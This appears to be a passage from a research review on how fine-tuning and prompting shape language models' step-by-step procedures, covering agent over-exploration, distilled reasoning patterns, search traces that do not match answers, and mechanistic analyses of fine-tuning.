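| 0 | Read the question | 12, 15, 12 | 13 |
| 1 | Searched for "backup" | 18, 20, 16 | 18 |
| 2 | Opened the scheduler | 27, 31, 29 | 29 |
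| 3 | Opened the settings file | 38, 41, 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Opened the tests | 39, 40, 38 | 39 |
| 5 | Opened the installation guide | 41, 39, 40 | 40 |
| 6 | Listed another folder | 36, 40, 38 | 38 |
| 7 | Searched for "backup" again | 40, 38, 39 | 39 |

Steps 3 and 5 share the highest mean, so the golden step is the earlier one, step 3, and four of the seven tool calls were over-exploration. But if the judge had scored the first answer at step 5 one point higher, at 42 instead of 41, the golden step would have been step 5, and only two calls would have been over-exploration.

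When the scores level off, the probe tends to place the golden step too late, so it probably understates over-exploration. Suppose the agent's answers are really equally good from step 3 to step 7. Chance then decides which of the five means is highest, and on average the golden step will fall at step 5, two steps too late. A tester could instead take the earliest step whose mean is within, say, two points of the best, which is step 3 under either score.

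The golden step also depends on the agent's ability. An agent that scores 12 at every step has a golden step of 0, although it never knew enough to answer well. A tester should check that the best score is good before treating the golden step as the point where the agent had enough information.

Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the forced answers levelled off while many runs continued. They show this in graphs but don't give the average number of calls after the golden step. In their example run, Qwen3-8B gave a better answer when forced to stop after its third tool call than it gave after 26 more.

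### Teaching an agent to stop

The same pattern appeared in 1,000 trajectories by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model often used to produce demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning on them raised Qwen3-8B's average number of tool calls from 18.1 to 22.7, and Ministral-3-8B's from 14.7 to 23.7. Their answers mostly improved, but the models also learned to explore for longer.

JET (Just-Enough Exploration Tuning) changes the demonstrations by cutting each trajectory at the golden step. It then adds a short statement, written by another model, that names the files examined and says they are enough to answer the question, followed by the best forced answer from that step. Because the statement is a small part of the text, JET weights its tokens five times as heavily in the loss. A statement that takes up 100 of 2,000 tokens then gets 21% of the total weight instead of 5%.

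Choi and colleagues applied this to Claude's trajectories and, separately, to the models' own attempts at 400 training questions. They tested the results on the benchmarks SWE-QA-Pro (260 questions, scored out of 50) and SWE-QA (720 questions, scored out of 100).

| Model and training | SWE-QA-Pro, calls | SWE-QA-Pro, score | SWE-QA, calls | SWE-QA, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 18.1 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 36.5 |
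| Qwen3, JET on its own attempts | 12.2 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3, Claude's full trajectories | 22.7 | 37.1 | 22.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3, JET on Claude's trajectories | 16.7 | 35.9 | 15.9 | 47.5 |
| Ministral, untrained | 14.7 | 35.8 | 14.7 | 46.3 |
| Ministral, JET on its own attempts | 12.9 | 34.8 | 13.1 | 46.0 |
| Ministral, Claude's full trajectories | 23.7 | 35.1 | 22.4 | 51.8 |
| Ministral, JET on Claude's trajectories | 19.1 | 36.9 | 18.4 | 53.8 |

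After training on its own shortened attempts, Qwen3 made about a third fewer calls and scored almost the same. So roughly a third of its original exploration seems to have added nothing to its average score. Ministral made 11% to 12% fewer calls, and its score fell by up to one point.

Some of Claude's late exploration was useful, however. On SWE-QA, Qwen3 scored 5.3 points lower after training on the shortened trajectories than on the full ones. Completeness accounted for the largest part of that loss, falling from 8.9 to 6.7 out of 20, while correctness fell only from 9.4 to 8.7. An agent that stops earlier may get the main point right but miss a file that a full explanation should mention.

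Ministral scored higher with JET than with the full trajectories. When trained on the full trajectories, it used up all its steps on about 40% of questions and failed to give a valid answer on 6% to 7%, even when forced to. Stopping earlier avoided most of these failures, which explains part of the improvement.

Choi and colleagues also cut the models' own attempts at a fixed point, to see whether shorter demonstrations would work as well. When they cut every attempt halfway, Ministral made only 6.8 calls on SWE-QA-Pro, but its score fell from 35.8 to 29.7. So training can teach an agent to stop before it knows enough. Counting statements such as "I have enough information" would not reveal this, because the agent could write one at any point. The timing of the cut also mattered for Qwen3, which made 15.9 calls after the same cut, more than with the golden step, and scored about a point lower.

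Prompting was less reliable. When Choi and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3 that it had 29 calls and updated it on how many remained, its average rose to 26.1 calls. The prompt recommended searching broadly while most of the budget was left, and Qwen3 apparently did this. Choi and colleagues did not test a plain instruction to answer as soon as the agent knows enough, so the prompted half of the four-cell test is missing.

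They trained each version once. When choosing which checkpoint of a JET model to test, they preferred those that made fewer calls than the comparison model on 60 validation questions, so the selection favoured a reduction in calls. They also did not run the forced-answer probe on the trained agents or identify which calls had disappeared. The averages could come from agents that stop at the right moment or from agents that stop too early on some questions and too late on others.

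### Copying a teacher's branches

Exploration can also pass from teacher to student in mathematical reasoning, where the steps are sentences instead of tool calls. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to the same set of about 500,000 problems and kept only those with correct answers. Four student models were then fine-tuned on each teacher's solutions.

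Students trained on gpt-oss's solutions scored higher on average across five mathematics benchmarks than those trained on R1's, by about 5 points for three of the student models and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the R1 students had a much lower training loss, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6, which means they had become better at predicting their teacher's text.

To compare the teachers' reasoning, Li, Xi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each step, roughly a sentence, in 100 solutions from each teacher. The labels were proposing a new idea, deducing something from the current one, verifying a result and backtracking. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1's solutions were also more than twice as long, so it made about 87 proposals per problem, compared with about 25 for gpt-oss.

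R1 also tended to make several proposals in a row. The probability that the step after a proposal was another proposal was 0.53 in R1's solutions and 0.34 in gpt-oss's. If each step depended only on the one before it, the average run would be 1/(1 − 0.53), or 2.1, proposals for R1 and 1.5 for gpt-oss. In the server example, a run of three would be suggesting a memory leak, then a rush of visitors, then a faulty disk, before testing any of them.

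The students copied the pattern. On new competition problems, the Qwen3-8B student trained on R1 was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than the student trained on gpt-oss. This is a better comparison than most in this field. Both students began as the same model and trained on the same problems, so the source of the solutions must account for most of the difference. The judge's labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 steps, but its instructions listed words such as "perhaps" as signs of a proposal. Some of what the students copied may therefore have been R1's hesitant wording.

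### Deleting steps and training again

A student can copy a pattern without being harmed by it. Li, Xi and colleagues reasoned that if many of R1's steps were redundant, removing some at random should do little damage, whereas removing steps from a tight chain of deductions should leave gaps that make the rest harder to learn from. They deleted 10% of the steps from every solution, about 26 per solution for R1 and 11 for gpt-oss, and trained new students from scratch on what remained.

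The students trained on gpt-oss lost more accuracy than those trained on R1, some of which improved. When the researchers deleted 10% of R1's steps, Qwen3-8B did better on two of the five benchmarks. The difference between the teachers remained when they deleted 20% or 30%. With 20% of R1's steps deleted, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard problems, rose from 24.5% by only about 1.2 percentage points, a relative gain of 5.0%.

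The experiment is good evidence that R1's solutions contain more redundancy, but it doesn't show that the redundant steps are the proposals. Random deletion removes every kind of step, and 62% of R1's steps were deductions. A long solution may also repeat its calculations, so a deleted result appears again later. A more direct test of the explanation would be to delete only proposals from one copy of the data and an equal number of deductions from another.

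Li, Xi and colleagues came closer to that with a filtering experiment. They ranked R1's solutions by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively", then trained some students on the half with the least branching and others on the half with the most. The table gives the students' average accuracy in per cent on the five benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
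|---|---|---|
| All of R1's | 57.4 | 49.5 |
| R1's, half with least branching | 59.6 | 50.7 |
| R1's, half with most branching | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| R1's, without the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| All of gpt-oss's | 62.7 | 54.6 |

The two halves are the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Length doesn't explain it either, since removing the longest solutions made the students worse. Perhaps this was because it removed many of the hardest problems, which may need long exploration.

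Filtering closed less than half of the gap to gpt-oss, so the teachers' solutions must differ in other useful ways. The paper reports the accuracy of the students trained on filtered data but not how often they made proposals, so it is likely but not certain that they improved because they branched less.

### Holding the history fixed

An agent can also explore too much by continuing to search after it has found what it needs. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (Gan, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, the simulated household that SKILL0 also used. If the task is to put a heated cup on a table, an agent that has picked up the cup may keep opening drawers instead of going to the microwave.

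Gan trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to name the current stage before each action. The stages are locate (find the object), transform (heat, cool or clean it) and deliver (put it where it belongs). A program added the correct labels to the demonstrations. At test, the model scores every allowed action together with each of the three stages:

score(stage, action) = Σ log p( token | history, earlier tokens )

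where the sum covers the tokens of the model's output. The agent carries out the action from the highest-scoring pair. A second model trained on the same demonstrations without the stages.

With 200 demonstrations, the model trained with stages completed 67.7% of unseen tasks and the other model completed 48.0%. The difference disappeared with more demonstrations, as both models completed 72.4% with 404 and 76.9% with 808.

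Whole trajectories from the 200-demonstration models suggest that the stages helped after the model had picked up the object. In 52 pairs of heating runs, both models picked up the right object. The model trained with stages then heated it in 49 of those pairs, and the model trained without them did so in 28. But the models had reached the object by different routes, so they had different histories and numbers of steps left, which could also have affected what they did next. Even when a model names the right stage and then acts correctly, the stage may not have influenced the action, because the history alone could have determined both.

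Gan therefore stopped recorded runs at 38 points and kept the history up to each point fixed. At every point, a set of rules identified the correct stage and at least one action that would make progress. He gave the model the correct stage, then each of the two wrong ones, and compared the actions it scored highest. He scored only the words of the action, so the stage label's own probability could not affect the choice.

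Suppose the agent is holding the cup, and consider some invented scores. When the stage is set to transform, going to the microwave scores −0.4 and opening a drawer scores −1.6, so the agent goes to the microwave. When the stage is set to locate, the scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so it opens the drawer. Only the stage has changed, so it must have caused the change of action.

Across three versions of the model trained with 200 demonstrations, the chosen action made progress in 83.3% of cases with the matching stage and 65.4% with a mismatched one. The rate was higher with the matching stage in all three versions, by 14.5, 18.4 and 21.1 percentage points. A count over whole trajectories can't provide this evidence because it doesn't show what the model would have done at the same moment with a different stage.

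In a control experiment, Gan shuffled the stage labels in the demonstrations among tasks of the same type and retrained the model. Success on 116 household tasks of the familiar kind fell from 55.2% to 37.6%, slightly below the 41.4% of the model trained without stages. To help, the labels had to fit the situation at least much of the time.

### When the tester supplies the stage

A test that supplies the stage doesn't measure whether a model can recognize the stage itself, which is a large part of the skill. An agent working alone has to notice that it has found the cup and that the search is over. A model could be poor at this and still respond perfectly when given the stage.

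There is some evidence that Gan's model could work out the stage. At the same 38 points, it chose an action that made progress in 84.2% of cases when it selected its own stage, about the same as when it was given the correct one, although the scoring rules differed slightly. The model trained without stages chose such an action in 71.9% of cases.

In 15 cases, only the model trained with stages made progress. In 11 of these, it chose the correct stage itself, and at least one wrong stage would have led it to a worse action. But these 11 cases come from only three tasks, mostly heating, and the chosen action stayed the same under a different scoring rule in only two of those cases. The link between stage and action is well supported on average, but its contribution to completed tasks is uncertain.

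The test also lacks a condition with no stage label, so the 18-point difference could mean that the right label helps, that a wrong one hurts performance, or both. The model presumably saw few histories with the wrong label in training, and an unusual input can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the procedure.

The stage label had less effect with more demonstrations, as the model increasingly made progress even when given the wrong label. So a model that shows a small effect may still have learned the procedure. It may have learned to choose the next action from the history, without depending on the label.

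### Strategic, random and repeated exploration

Two agents can explore for the same amount of time and learn very different amounts. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) classifies exploration by what an agent could learn from each step. The agents had to discover a hidden formula, such as D = A + B × C, by choosing values for A, B and C and observing D. The models were not fine-tuned for the study, so the results show how models behave without such training, both with and without guidance.

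A program sorted the agents' experiments into three kinds. The server examples are invented.

- **Strategic:** the agent changes one variable and leaves the others alone, such as moving the backup to the night and changing nothing else.
- **Random:** the agent changes several variables together, such as moving the backup and adding memory on the same day. If the slowdown disappears, it can't tell which change was responsible.
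- **Repeated:** the agent tries the same values again, which adds nothing when the system always gives the same result.

The table gives average percentages for three models (Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion), each on 24 formulas.

| Input | Strategic | Random | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22 | 76 | 3 |
| Three worked examples | 62 | 28 | 9 |
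| Guidance | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Guidance and three examples | 85 | 9 | 6 |

Guidance raised the strategic share from 21.63% to 91.64%, an average instruction gap of 70 points. This is unsurprising, since the guidance told the agent to change only one variable at a time. Like the untrained model in the server example, these models can explore systematically but rarely do so without being told to.

The guidance also improved the results, though most attempts still failed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen found 6.3% of 174 formulas without it and 20.1% with it. But besides advising exploration, the full guidance fixed the order of the steps, prompted the agent to reason about each result and gave it feedback on whether its formula was correct. Knežević and colleagues tested the advice on exploration more directly by adding it to a version that only fixed the structure. With the advice, the share of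 formulas found rose from 2.9% to 8.6% for the smaller Qwen, from 11.5% to 20.1% for the larger one and from 14.9% to 19.5% for Llama.

Even so, the strategic share is a poor predictor of which model will succeed. Without guidance, the smaller Qwen explored strategically more often than Llama (31% versus 26%) but found fewer formulas (9.2% versus 12.6%). An agent may collect good data and then fail to work out the formula. Longer exploration didn't reliably help either. When the researchers increased the first round of guided experiments from seven to ten, with three worked examples in the input, the larger Qwen's success on three-variable formulas fell from 44.8% to 36.2%. The drop is about five formulas out of 58, so it could be due to chance.

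The categories are also less precise than they seem. Changing several variables together can be a sensible way to test a formula the agent already has in mind, but the program could not detect that purpose. The written definition compares each experiment with the one before it, yet in one of the paper's examples of strategic exploration, the agent returns A to its original value and changes B in the same step, so both variables differ from the previous experiment. A tester should compare each experiment with all the earlier ones.

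### Searching too long and stopping too soon

A higher exploration rate can mean that a model has learned to investigate, that it has copied a teacher's unnecessary steps, or that it no longer stops when it has enough information. Average length is also ambiguous. Suppose ten server faults each need 2 checks and ten others each need 10. An agent that always makes 6 checks has the same average as one that makes exactly as many as each fault needs, but it makes 4 too many on every easy fault and 4 too few on every hard one.

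The developer can measure the two errors separately. If n is the number of steps the agent took and i* is the golden step, then

excess = max(0, n − i*)

shortfall = max(0, i* − n)

Both average 2 per fault for the agent that always makes 6 checks, and both are zero for the other agent. The developer should not subtract one from the other, since the errors would cancel.

Measuring the shortfall requires an addition to Choi and colleagues' probe. An agent's record ends when it answers, so the probe can't find a golden step later than that. The developer has to remove the answer, make the agent continue to a fixed limit, and then force answers along the longer record. Telling the agent to continue is acceptable here because the aim is to measure how much exploration the task needed. The number of steps the agent chose to take must still come from the original run.

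A test that needs fewer resources adapts Gan's fixed histories but changes the evidence instead of the stage. The developer prepares two copies of the same server investigation. The logs in one copy show that the slowdown disappeared on the day the backup failed to run, while the logs in the other show that it occurred that day as usual. The agent then takes its next step, with no hint about whether to stop.

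If an agent answers in half the runs with either copy, it has only a general tendency to stop at about that point. If it answers in 80% of runs with the first copy and 15% with the second, the evidence is affecting its decision. The developer should also test the model from before fine-tuning on the same pairs, since fine-tuning on long demonstrations could make a model worse at stopping.

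## Procedures whose every step can be checked

Deciding whether a model has investigated a slow server for long enough takes judgement, and most of the counts so far have relied on a language model for it. When the procedure is an algorithm, a program can work out what each step should contain and compare it with what the model wrote, as Jansen did for the sums in QOC. The program can also find the first step that went wrong, which a language model judge often can't do reliably. The drawback is that algorithms such as long division are much more rigid than the procedure for diagnosing a fault.

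### Long division from 200 demonstrations

Recchia (2021), in *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration*, used 200 demonstrations to fine-tune the smallest version (125 million parameters) of GPT-Neo, an early open language model, to find the remainder after a division. An earlier model trained on two million questions and answers had solved fewer than 40% of these problems.

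Each demonstration records the actions of someone working on squared paper. "Write" puts a symbol in a square, "look" reads the symbol in a square, and "clear" wipes the scratch area. Remarks in curly brackets note facts, such as which of two digits is larger, without changing the paper. To divide 1862 by 16, the demonstrator writes out the problem, looks at 16 and 18, and notes that 8 is larger than 6, so 16 goes into 18. The demonstrator then adds 16 repeatedly in the scratch area until the total exceeds 18, subtracts, brings down the next digit, and continues until only the remainder, 6, is left.

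Recchia trained four versions of the model on demonstrations with different amounts of detail and tested each on 500 new questions. During testing, each version received only the question.

| What the demonstrations contained | Correct remainders |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 1.8% |
| Writing | 1.0% |
| Writing and looking | 60.2% |
| Writing, looking and remarks | 81.8% |

The first row is the kind of control that the CoCoT and QOC experiments lacked. Training on two hundred questions with answers taught the model almost nothing, so training on similar questions can't explain the 81.8%. The second row is more surprising, because those demonstrations contain every number a person would write on paper. Without the "look" actions, the model had to infer which earlier digits each new digit depended on. A demonstration can therefore show every intermediate result and still omit information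 a model needs to learn the procedure.

A script also corrected some errors by the two better versions during testing. If the model wrote a 5 in a square and later read it back as an 8, the script changed the 8 to a 5 and let the model continue. Recchia describes such cases as rare but gives no results without the script, so the scores partly reflect its corrections.

The training gain is unusually easy to estimate in this experiment because Recchia invented the notation, so an untrained model's rate of using it unprompted must be close to zero. But the test questions kept the unusual format of the training questions, with a number before every character, which could have acted as a cue. The results therefore don't show whether the model would work through a division that a user typed normally.

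Recchia read the 91 runs in which the best model gave a wrong answer and recorded the first error in each:

- In 44 runs, everything was right until the model copied the remainder into its final remark.
- In 13, it miscopied a number from one part of the paper to another.
- In 12, it miscopied the question at the start.
- In 12, it made a mistake in comparing two numbers.
- In 6, it made a mistake in subtraction.
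- In 4, something else went wrong, usually a missing action such as bringing down a digit.

The first error was a copying error in 69 of the 91 failures and a missing step in very few. In 44 of the failed runs, the model did the whole division correctly and failed only at the end, so the score of 81.8% leaves out some successful uses of the procedure. The score may also include some unsuccessful uses, because Recchia did not check the working in the 409 runs with correct answers.

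### A path search and its checker

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did check the working behind correct answers. They trained models on the recorded steps of A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that finds the shortest path through a maze. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of moves taken so far, g, to an estimate of the moves still needed, h, which ignores walls:

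f = g + h

A* always continues from the waiting cell with the lowest total. Suppose the goal is three cells to the right of the start. The cell just right of the start has a total of 1 + 2 = 3, and the cell above the start has 1 + 4 = 5, so A* tries the one on the right first. If that is a dead end, A* goes back to the cell above the start.

In the training data, these steps are written as `create 1 0 c1 c2`, `create 0 1 c1 c4` and `close 1 0 c1 c2`. Each line gives an action, the cell's two coordinates, and the values of g and h. "Create" adds a cell to the open list, which holds the cells A* has yet to process, and "close" moves it to the list of cells A* has processed.

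The checker keeps its own copy of both lists and replays the model's trace line by line. It rejects the whole trace if any line is malformed, enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The trace must also reach the goal, and the model's final path must be the one its trace leads to.

However, the list of errors doesn't include closing a cell when another had a lower total, and Valmeekam and colleagues say they did not check whether traces were optimal. Because an automatic checker tests only the parts of a procedure written into it, a trace could apparently pass without following the rule that distinguishes A* from less efficient searches.

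### Correct paths with invalid traces

The main models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. One trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls.

The first model found a correct path in 79.9% of 1,000 new mazes without loops, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. The second model found a correct path in 56.2% of new mazes with random walls, and 81.1% of those paths came with a valid trace, while the rest followed a trace containing an error.

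That proportion may vary considerably between training runs. Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the second model from a different random start and reported 64.9% correct paths and 58.9% trace validity. Validity in this run is slightly below accuracy on all five kinds of maze tested, so it may be a share of all mazes rather than of correct paths. If so, about 91% of the correct paths had valid traces. Both 58.9% and 91% are far from 81.1%.

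Errors became more common in longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It found a correct path in 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path in 16.2%, and 51.8% of those paths had valid traces (42 of 81, 95% interval 41% to 62%).

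Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanism, but the results are also consistent with a milder interpretation. If each line takes five tokens, a trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 lines. A model that got 99.92% of lines right, with independent errors, would produce an error-free trace only about half the time. Length doesn't explain all the invalid traces, since about 78% of the longer traces would have been valid at the per-line error rate found within the training range. So the model became less reliable on longer searches, but it still got nearly every line right in the traces that led to correct paths. Seeing this requires the share of correct lines and the position of the first error, not just the share of fully valid traces.

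### Training on another maze's trace

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the search traces in the training data, so each maze kept its correct path but had a different maze's trace. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
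| No loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled traces wrote out searches of the wrong maze that often went straight through walls, but then gave the correct path at least as often as the models trained on correct traces. For the mazes with random walls, the result held with a different random start and a different shuffle.

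Training on search traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, but the model's traces had nothing to do with the maze it was given, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned to search.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths widened the gap between how often the model found a correct path and how often it produced a trace without an error. For the model that had learned from correct traces of random-wall mazes, the average share of correct paths across five kinds of maze rose from 45% to 68%, while the share of all its traces without an error fell from 39.7% to 32.8%.

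Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that intermediate text, whether or not a person can understand it, may work like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer more likely. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes a related idea, that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one token to the next, and that their ordinary English meaning is a poor guide to what they store. The shuffling experiment is consistent with both ideas but doesn't test them, because it doesn't show what the model used the irrelevant trace for.

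### The same test on a pretrained model

Because these models started from random values, the results may not carry over to fine-tuning. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues report a smaller experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the search written out in English sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct paths on three kinds of maze, only the first of which appeared in training.

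| Training data | No loops | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Traces from other mazes | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

These results suggest that correct steps are useful, contrary to the main results, though Valmeekam and colleagues call the two sets largely consistent. Traces from other mazes were no better than no traces. Correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points on mazes with long corridors, and every correct path on the first two kinds of maze came with a valid trace. The model seems to have learned to search those mazes properly. In the caves, where only about a third of its correct paths had valid traces, it did worse than the model trained on paths alone.

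The prompt in this experiment also told the model to run A* and specified the wording of each line. If the test prompt did the same, the perfect validity rate was measured with those instructions, and the model's behaviour when given only a maze is unknown.

### When the model needs the steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the same researchers, suggests when irrelevant traces stop working. It uses generated school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Each problem also includes quantities that aren't needed to answer the question. The checker tests whether each step uses the correct earlier quantities, so it can catch a step that reaches the right number from the wrong source. For example,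 if two quantities both equal 21 and the model adds the wrong one, the sum is correct but the trace is invalid.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Within that range, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which had 23 operations, the model trained on correct traces answered 58.0% correctly, but 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and were invalid only because they used the wrong quantities, so a checker that only redid the arithmetic would have passed them.

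The researchers also trained models on traces from other problems and on traces with some tokens shuffled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| From other problems | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
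| 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

The model trained on other problems' traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. At fifteen, its accuracy was close to that of always answering zero. Apparently it could solve short problems without useful written steps but needed them for longer ones. The same distinction may explain the maze results. Qwen3-8B learned to solve loop-free mazes almost perfectly from paths alone, so a model of that size, at least, doesn't need a written search to solve them.

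Light shuffling left accuracy unchanged, although none of the model's traces passed the checker. These traces still contained most of the right calculation, slightly garbled. Validity can therefore be 0% whether the traces are about the wrong problem or nearly right, and only scoring individual steps would distinguish the two cases.

Another experiment tested whether the model planned its solutions. The model trained on correct traces usually calculated only what the question needed, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the model still did calculations for the original question. It may leave out unnecessary steps partly because it copies this pattern from the training traces.

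Valid steps can also lead to a wrong answer, because a search can make only legal moves and never reach its goal. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a model trained on traces of a search for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. In one set of results, about 94% of the model's operations were legal, but only 25% of its final expressions equalled the target. In another, about 96% of its operations were legal, and 71% of its final expressions equalled the target.

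### Following an algorithm written in the prompt

A developer can also put the algorithm in the prompt instead of training the model on it. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models follow the steps in this case. Each prompt gives two numbers, S1 and S2, and a list of steps such as S3 = S1 + S2 and S4 = S3 − S2. The model only has to do each calculation in order. The lists have between 5 and 95 steps, and in the hardest version a step can use results from up to seven steps earlier. Fifteen models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters attempted 55,000 of these problems.

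On average, the models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step lists and 20% of the 95-step lists. Letting steps refer up to seven steps back instead of one lowered accuracy by about 24 points.

These averages combine easy and hard tasks. If every step had the same chance of error, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would imply about 91% accuracy per step, and the models would complete almost none of the 95-step lists. They still got a fifth right because some tasks stayed easy at any length. Models were about 35 percentage points more accurate on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and an answer had to match the reference to three decimal places, so some failures probably had more to do with the precision of huge numbers than with the order of steps.

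Panda and colleagues looked for several kinds of failure in the models' responses.

**Missing answers.** The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell by 25 points between the shortest and longest lists. This drop could explain up to about half of the 43-point fall in accuracy, although some of the missing answers would have been wrong anyway.

**Skipped steps.** The share of responses with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and by 54 for Qwen3-4B. A program counted labels such as "Step 3" without checking the sums beside them, so it can misclassify a good response. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly completes a five-step list but uses seven labelled steps, because it labels the two starting values as steps 1 and 2. The program would count this as too many steps.

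**Early answers.** Mistral-7B answered 12 to one problem before doing any of the steps. It then did all five correctly, reached 8, and still gave 12 as its final answer. A count of correct steps would give this response full marks, although the steps had no effect on the answer. The abstract also mentions models correcting a wrong first answer, but this was very rare. Accepting any correct answer in a response, instead of only the first, raised accuracy by about 0.03 points.

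The prompt may have caused some of the skipping. It instructs the model to show all intermediate steps, but also includes the line "the output must contain only the tagged answer". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer without any visible steps, which follows only the second instruction. It had the highest accuracy of the fifteen models, at 60%.

These results matter for the four-cell test because training can raise the completion rate of a long procedure far above the prompted rate. Suppose an untrained model completes a 95-step procedure in 20% of runs when instructed and never does so unasked, while a fine-tuned model completes it unasked in 30%. The training gain is 30 points, or 150% of the effect of the instruction. Training could produce this result by making each step more reliable as well as by making the model start the procedure. The tester should therefore report how many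 runs start the procedure, how many steps those runs complete correctly, and how many runs reach the end.

### A new mechanism or a thin layer over an old one

All the evidence discussed so far comes from what models write. Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether fine-tuning built a new ability or changed how the model uses an old one. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) does this with models small enough to study closely.

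In their main set-up, a small model first learns several tasks with strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, nearly all the counting examples ask about a, and only one in a thousand asks about b. The researchers then fine-tune the model to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string has exactly one more b than a, so the model can get the right answer either by learning to count b or by counting a as before and adding one.

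A model that counts b's and one that counts a's and adds one give different answers unless the string has exactly one more b than a. For a string with four a's and seven b's, the first answers 7 and the second answers 5. When b had been rare in the original training, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with one more b than a, which suggests that it was counting a's and adding one.

Jain and colleagues call the added part of such a solution a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that remains in place. They found several signs of it:

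- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the model count a again and made it worse at counting b.
- A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still read off the number of a's, so the model was still calculating it.
- When the researchers trained the fine-tuned model to count a again, it relearned the task faster than a comparison model that had originally learned to count b.

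They conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities much, but this has limits even in their own experiments. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each training step) altered the original ability more. When the original training had included b often enough, the model usually learned to count b properly instead of using the shortcut, unless the pattern held in every fine-tuning example.

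In a more natural task, they fine-tuned models that write short children's stories to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in one fine-tuned model, but only from 12% to 31% in a comparison model that had never seen twists. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, so this difference could easily be chance. The losses are better evidence. They fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never fell as low in the comparison models.

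Jain and colleagues cite two papers from about the same time, by Kotha and colleagues (2023) and Prakash and colleagues (2024), that reached similar conclusions in other settings. Hewitt and colleagues later found that training on responses alone can bring out instruction following, which is also consistent with these conclusions, although they didn't examine the models' internal workings.

These results don't show that fine-tuning can only add a thin layer. The counting models learned to give a number, not to write out a series of steps, and Jain and colleagues deliberately gave them a shortcut based on an ability they already had. Recchia's model had no existing ability to divide on squared paper in an invented notation. It may still have assembled the procedure from abilities it did have, such as copying and comparing digits, but nobody has examined its internals to find out.

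Evidence about written steps is harder to interpret when it comes from the model's internal activity. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, a classifier predicted from this activity whether the final answer would be correct, and its predictions improved as the trace went on. This suggests that the activity increasingly reflects whether the model's search is succeeding. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the model relies on this information when choosing its next step.

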